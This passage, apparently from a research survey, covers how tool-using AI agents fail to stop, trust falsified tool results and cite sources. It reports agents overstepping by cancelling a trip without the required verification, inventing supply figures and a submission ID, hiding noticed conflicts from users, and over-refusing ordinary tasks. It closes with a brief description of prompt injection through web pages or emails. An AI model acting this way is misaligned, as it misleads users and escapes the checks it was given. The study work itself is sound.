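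Recognising a missing tool and giving up on a broken one seem to be separate skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised missing tools every time but stopped only 60.3% of the time when a tool was broken, while GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. Each kind of problem has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model ran them once, so gaps of about 10 points mean little, but the gaps here are much larger.

An agent's success on the ordinary tasks barely predicts whether it will stop when it should. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the ordinary tasks and stopped on 59.1% of the tasks where they should have stopped. Within each model, success on an ordinary task had a correlation of about −0.1 with success on its paired task.

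### Seeing the problem and carrying on

Liu and colleagues also checked whether agents failed because they hadn't seen the problem. They examined 1,637 runs in which only a tool result could reveal the problem, such as a failing tool, contradictory evidence or an unexpected risk. The agents stopped correctly in 62.6% of the runs. In 27.6%, the problem appeared in a tool result and the agent went ahead anyway. In 8.6%, the agent never came across the problem, and in 1.2% it acted too early to have seen it. About three-quarters of the failures therefore happened after a tool result had shown the problem.

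In one task, the agent had to cancel a trip, but only if a tool first verified the traveller. The tool returned an error every time. GPT-5 tried it four times and refused to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried it five times and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never called the tool. It checked the user's account itself, then cancelled. This resembles the robot that turned on the shower, since the agent used something available that served roughly the same purpose.

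The clearest hallucinated entities come from a disaster-relief task. The agent was supposed to check what supplies were available before requesting them, but it had no tool for checking. Gemini 3 Flash called no tools, yet it reported 1,200 bottles of water, 450 medical kits and the ID of a submission that didn't exist. Claude Opus 4.7 named the missing tool and offered the user three ways to proceed.

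An agent that held back from the action without telling the user why counted as a failure, which happened in 17.8% of the runs in which an agent should have stopped. If these runs counted as correct, the best overall score would rise from about 59% to 75%. The stricter rule makes sense for a user who would otherwise wait for an email that nobody sent, but silence does less harm than an invented submission.

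### Stopping too soon

An agent can also give up when the thing it needs does exist. In one of the ordinary tasks, the user gave the booking reference IFOYYZ, but the verification tool needed a longer internal ID. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 passed it the booking reference, got the error "Traveler not found" and stopped. Ten other models looked up the internal ID first and finished the task. In another task, an event was stored in one of three systems. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each searched one system, found nothing and gave up, while Claude Opus 4.7 searched all three.

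A "not found" message may mean that the object doesn't exist, that the agent used the wrong identifier, or that it looked in the wrong place. The agent has to rule out the last two before it reports that the object doesn't exist, which takes more feedback.

### Why agents keep going

In *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that agents learn to proceed even without the information or permission they need, because training rewards and benchmark scores both favour proceeding. They call this compliance bias.

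A simple calculation shows how scoring could have this effect. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a finished task and 0 for anything else. An agent with any chance p of success then does better on average by trying than by refusing. Now suppose a wrong action costs c points. Trying earns p − (1 − p)c on average, which beats the 0 points for refusing only if

p > c / (1 + c)

If emailing the wrong person is three times as bad as emailing the right one is good, c is 3 and the agent should be more than 75% sure before it sends the email. A planner guessing among twenty colleagues has a 5% chance of being right. Under the first scoring rule it should always guess, but here it should refuse or ask even if c is only 0.1, because the threshold is then about 9%.

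If the problem is partly where a model sets this threshold, an instruction might move it. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to three models' prompts, telling them to check that the request was clear, consistent and possible with their tools, and to refuse or ask if it was not. The table shows the percentages without and with the instruction.

| Model | Ordinary tasks done | Stopped when it should | Both tasks in a pair correct |
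|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 → 84.7 | 44.0 → 75.1 | 40.1 → 62.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.9 → 87.6 | 43.0 → 67.0 | 36.9 → 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.1 → 56.4 | 79.0 → 92.9 | 59.1 → 51.2 |

The instruction helped far more here than the similar one in *The Reasoning Trap*, perhaps because these models are much larger and had not just been trained to call a tool every time. It was also more detailed, and the researchers wrote it with the eight kinds of problem in mind, so a company that couldn't anticipate the problems might gain less. A milder sentence that only allowed the model to ask or decline raised Gemini 3 Flash to 55.6% of pairs and DeepSeek V4 Pro to 47.8%.

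Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and the instruction made it worse overall. It stopped on nearly all the tasks where it should have, but failed to complete almost half of the ordinary ones.

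## Tests in which the tool result is false or contradicts the model

An agent that reads its tool results can still use a wrong name if a result is wrong. Researchers have studied this by falsifying results, and by comparing a model's answers from memory with its answers from tools. Agents often repeat a false result even when they could have answered correctly without the tool. Even so, web search greatly reduces how many sources models make up.

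### Two opposite errors

When a tool result and the model's memory disagree and one of them is right, the agent can err by accepting a false result or by overriding a true one from memory. For example, Shirley Temple played Corliss Archer. An agent whose model knows this makes the first error if it follows a search result that names someone else. It makes the second if the search correctly names Temple but the model misremembers the actress as Madonna and the agent writes "Madonna".

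Only the second error produces a hallucinated entity as defined here, because a name copied from a false result has a source. Feedback could therefore remove every hallucinated entity from an agent's calls and still leave wrong names in them.

Reducing one error can easily increase the other. Let w be the share of these disagreements in which the tool is right, and t the probability that the agent follows the tool. If the agent can't tell true results from false ones, t is the same for both, and its share of wrong choices is

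(1 − w)t + w(1 − t)

When the tool and the model disagree, an agent that follows the tool less often accepts fewer false results but overrides more true ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool is right in 80% of disagreements. An agent that always follows it is wrong in 20% of them. An agent that follows it at random half the time accepts a false result in 10% and overrides a true one in 40%, so it is wrong in 50%. To reduce both errors, the agent needs some evidence about which results are false, such as a second source or an implausible value.

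### False results from search, summaries and code

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models three tools and falsified what the tools returned:

- For web search, they used 418 factual questions and had a language model rewrite the search results to support a wrong answer. For a question about the German chancellor, the wrong answer was the former chancellor Olaf Scholz, the number 11 (the answer to a different question) or an invented person called Teslan Fengrave.
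- For summaries, the agent asked a second language model to summarise papers and novels. The researchers replaced a main claim with a false one or added a false claim. One altered summary described the Transformer, a type of neural network built on a mechanism called attention, as using convolution instead.
- For code, the agent ran programs to solve 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided each number in the output by a fixed factor and reversed its sign in half of the problems.

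The table shows how often the false content appeared in the agent's final answer, as a percentage of the cases where a tool returned it. The last column covers only items the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Tool | False content | All items | Items the model knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Web search | Answer to another question | 12.6 | 6.6 |
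| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9 | 26.8 |
| Summary | Main claim replaced | 40.1 | 26.8 |
| Summary | False claim added | 27.3 | 19.9 |
| Code | Number wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5 | 33.5 |
| Code | Number wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5 | 22.7 |

The last column is the better measure of misplaced trust, since an agent that doesn't know the answer has little basis for rejecting the tool's result. The row for invented names is the most relevant to hallucinated entities. Agents repeated invented answers about three times as often as real answers to other questions, probably because "Teslan Fengrave" looks like a chancellor's name. That row also includes absurd values such as the year 54543, which are easier to spot, so the rate for names alone may be higher than 36.9%.

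The search test was harsher than ordinary use because all the altered results for a question supported the same wrong answer, so an agent that searched again to check would have found confirmation. Trusting a recent web page over memory is also sensible when a fact changes often, but agents adopted the plausible wrong answer to 59.7% of the questions whose answers never change, and to 53.9% of those they had answered correctly on their own. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading the altered results.

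The code results are harder to excuse, because the four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems without a tool. When the tool returned a number wrong by a factor of up to 2, they repeated it in 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. Agents caught obvious errors more often. Across all models, they adopted 56.3% of these false numbers when the sign was right and 14.7% when it was reversed.

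In a comparison of six models, the models adopted the false number 40.2% of the time when it came from the code tool and 1.8% of the time when the user stated it in a message. The prompts may explain part of that gap, since the prompt for the tool version included an instruction to use the tool.

Stronger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the plausible wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time. On the questions they had answered correctly without searching, the rate was 33% to 40%. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so the differences between models mean little.

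In another test, Yang and colleagues had six models find a literary fact, look up a value for it in a supplied table and then calculate with that value. When the tools returned true results, the models solved more than 98% of the tasks. When the tools returned a false fact and a false calculation, the models solved 26.2% if the fact came from a summary and 19.8% if it came from a search.

Agents followed a false reading report 94.7% of the time on multiple-choice questions about long texts, the highest rate in the study. They followed it 91.9% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without it. The highest rate is less informative than it looks because the agents had not seen the texts. Without the report, they averaged only 40.3% with four options to choose from, so many of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

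### Noticing a conflict and using the false result anyway

Some agents repeated a false result after questioning it. Two Qwen models provide their full written reasoning, so the researchers could check what it contained just before the final answer. When these models adopted a false number from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. When they adopted a false search result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of runs and contained the correct answer in 18% and 29%.

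The "conflict" label covers remarks about rounding and formatting as well as doubts about the value itself, so mentions of the correct value are stronger evidence. The rates were much lower for two small GPT models (4% to 15% for conflicts), but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave out such remarks.

Users rarely learned of these doubts. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning. Most of the warnings came from one model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, and excluding that model the figure was 1.5%. The agents in *AgentAbstain* also went ahead after a tool result had shown a problem.

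The internal activity of three of the models also contained information about the error. The researchers trained a simple classifier on that activity, taken just after the result arrived, to tell true code results from false ones. It scored between 0.993 and 1.000, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models used this information much less than the classifier did when they answered.

### Instructions, labels and training

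Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models: to compare each result with the model's own knowledge, to check conflicting results with further tool calls, and to report conflicts to the user. Each table cell gives accuracy with true results, then the adoption rate for plausible false ones, both in per cent.

| Instruction | Search | Summaries | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 / 75.4 | 68.1 / 39.0 | 99.8 / 40.2 |
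| Compare with own knowledge | 90.9 / 67.6 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 100.0 / 31.2 |
| Check with more tool calls | 94.2 / 70.0 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 |
| Report conflicts | 93.3 / 72.0 | 66.4 / 38.0 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

The instruction to compare results with memory reduced adoption of false results most for search and summaries, but it also lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points when the results were true. The instruction to check with more tool calls barely lowered that accuracy, probably because it gave the agent a reason to seek more evidence instead of just trusting the tool less. It may help more in ordinary use, because in this test a second search returned the same false answer.

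Labels on the search results had a small effect. When told to consider the labels, agents adopted 70.3% of false answers labelled low-reliability and 74.9% of those labelled high-reliability. Labels naming a source made even less difference. Agents adopted 72.2% of false answers attributed to Reuters and 72.0% of those attributed to Reddit.

The researchers also trained three models on search questions. The next table again gives the models' accuracy with true results, followed by how often they adopted false ones.

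| Training | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 / 83.1 | 94.5 / 68.8 | 95.5 / 67.2 |
| Imitating good runs, some of which resist false results | 90.7 / 78.6 | 85.6 / 78.6 | 91.9 / 71.6 |
| Preferring resistance to adoption | 91.1 / 78.4 | 93.8 / 67.4 | 95.2 / 66.1 |
| Reward for correct answers | 92.1 / 80.6 | 94.7 / 71.3 | 95.5 / 68.1 |

Only the second method lowered adoption in all three models, and the drop was clearly larger than chance only for Qwen3-30B. Imitating good runs made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures. These were fairly small training runs on made-up search results, so they don't show what a developer could achieve by including false results throughout a model's training.

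Changing the models' internal activity directly had mixed effects. The researchers measured the average difference in a model's activity between false and true code results, then added that difference to its activity while it was writing. At the strongest setting, all three models adopted fewer false numbers but lost accuracy when the results were true. At a weak setting, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer false numbers without losing accuracy on true results.

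### When the tool's answer and the model's memory disagree

Tool results sometimes also disagree with a model's memory when nobody has falsified them. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) asked models each question twice, once using only memory and once using only tools. The questions came from school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a broad test of academic subjects. The table shows the percentage of all questions on which the two answers differed, and which answer was right.

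| Model | Answers differ | Only tool right | Only memory right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 7.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.3 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 9.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 26.9 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 75.4 | 5.6 | 33.4 | 36.4 |
| Groq-Llama-3-8B | 83.2 | 1.2 | 38.1 | 44.0 |
| Watt-8B | 48.6 | 4.8 | 18.9 | 24.9 |

When either the tool or the model's memory was right, but not both, the tool was right about two to three times as often as memory for the first three models. Memory was right more often for the other four. The smaller models probably called the tools badly, for example with the wrong arguments, which Cheng and colleagues list as one cause of conflict. A tool such as a calculator rarely makes mistakes itself, so many of the false tool answers may have been due to the models' own mistakes.

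Conflicts were most common in mathematics, science and engineering, less common for obscure facts, and rarest in the humanities and social sciences. By type of task, the rates were roughly:

- often above 70–80% for arithmetic and algorithms
- 50–60% for questions that chain several retrieved facts
- 30–40% for common-sense reasoning
- lower for checking whether a statement is true

Accuracy on questions with a conflict was 4.5 points lower in mathematics and 0.5 points lower in the humanities and social sciences. These figures are only a rough guide, because the paper reports an overall average conflict rate of 49.8%, while the seven rates in its table average 39.9%.

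The researchers then showed each model both of its answers and asked it to resolve the conflict. GPT-4o gave a wrong answer in 41.7% of cases where only its memory had been right, and in 41.9% of cases where only the tool had been right. It therefore chose wrongly in about 42% of the conflicts where only one answer was right, which is only slightly better than choosing at random. Based on the table, always following the tool would have been wrong in only 27% of these conflicts.

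The results for the three smallest models are hard to interpret. These models almost never erred when only memory was right, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that they rely on memory alone. But a model that relied on memory alone would be wrong in nearly every case where only the tool was right, and these models were wrong in 16% to 51% of those cases.

Warning the models about possible misinformation lowered GPT-4o's conflict rate only from 14.1% to 13.8%. Giving them extra retrieved documents lowered it further, to 11.5% for GPT-4o and from 26.9% to 17.9% for Qwen-2.5-72B. But a lower conflict rate doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, because the tool and the model's memory can agree on a wrong answer.

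### A wrong identifier passed to the next step

A false result does more damage when later steps depend on it. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Qwen3-8B, a small open model, served as a planner and handed searches and calculations to helper models. The planner had the correct identifier in its memory, but the search helper returned a different one. The coding helper then used the wrong identifier in its calculation and produced a wrong final answer.

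Replanning on failure would probably not have caught this error, and a placeholder would have passed on the same wrong value. Stepwise planning gave the agent a chance to compare the identifier with its memory, but it accepted the search result.

The same setup also produced an example in which feedback worked. The question asked for the castle in the city where the performer of *Never Too Loud* was formed. Without tools, the model guessed London and answered with the Tower of London. With search, it found that the performer was Danko Jones, a band from Toronto, and then found the city's castle, Casa Loma. In both this example and the previous one, the agent used a search result in its next step, and the outcome depended only on whether that result was accurate.

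When Qwen3-8B could call tools directly, its accuracy rose from 4.0% to 10.5% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that chain several facts, but fell from 44.9% to 39.9% on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The GPQA drop is only ten questions and could be chance, but the larger Qwen3-32B's score also fell, by 6.5 points. Żywot and colleagues attribute the loss to retrieved text overriding correct knowledge, though they did not count how often this happened.

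Letting the planner reason before it acted raised the helper system's GPQA score from 42.4% to 58.6% and cut the number of tool calls on that test from 72 to 5. With so few tool results left to handle, the improvement can't have come mainly from handling them better. The agent avoided many possible false results by making fewer calls, which works only when the answer is already in the model's memory.

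### Invented sources and real sources that don't support the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured how web search changes the facts and sources in a model's answers. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second model generates two follow-up questions in each conversation. Except in programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim, and a judging system retrieves and reads the source.

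A claim counts as hallucinated if its source doesn't exist, if the citation gets the source's details wrong, or if the source doesn't support the claim. In programming, an answer counts as hallucinated if it uses a package, function or argument that doesn't exist. The table gives the hallucination rate without and with web search, in per cent.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 |
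|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 → 35.6 | 44.8 → 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 → 52.6 | 84.0 → 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 → 48.8 | 85.6 → 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 → 15.8 | 25.7 → 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 30.2 |

Search lowered the rate in six of the eight cases. The two increases, for GPT-5.2 in law and Claude in programming, are small enough to be due to chance. Newer models have replaced both models, and the questions are deliberately hard, so the rates don't describe ordinary use.

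For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the citation itself was wrong. Subtracting that figure from the total gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Model | Source missing or wrongly described | Real source, unsupported claim | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
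| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |

An invented paper is a hallucinated entity, so the first column is unusually direct evidence that tool results reduce such errors. Search cut these failures by about four-fifths for both models. But the comparison, like the one in the labelled ReAct transcripts, is with a model that has no tools rather than with an agent that plans ahead.

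The second column barely changed for GPT-5.2. With search, the model cited far more real papers, but it still attributed claims to many of them that they didn't contain. For example, it described the SimpleQA test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper that introduced the test requires answers that don't change over time. A check of names alone would miss this error because the paper exists and the citation is correct.

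Part of the problem was that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results. A model that has seen only a title and a short extract must get the details from memory or leave them out. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude more encyclopedia-like pages, which may explain much of the difference between them. The judging system was also less reliable at deciding whether a source supported the claim. It agreed with human judges on 87.9% of those decisions, compared with 97.0% of decisions about whether a source was real.

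Invented sources can also persist through a conversation, as the TEA did in the Pokémon agent's notes. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect citations in a first answer appeared again in later ones.

In a separate test without search, Fan and colleagues asked about artworks and papers that were obscure or made up. The models more often declined to answer about the made-up ones and more often invented details about the obscure ones. They may still accept a made-up name that comes from a tool, since the agents in the overreliance study repeated more than a third of the invented answers they found in search results.

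### A security reason to plan ahead

Reading tool results before planning also creates a security risk. A web page or email may come from someone whose goals differ from the user's, and its text can redirect the planner. This is one reason some designers fix the plan before any tool runs, so that later text can fill a placeholder but can't add a step. However, the agent then can't add a step when an accurate result shows that one is needed, and a false name can still fill a placeholder.
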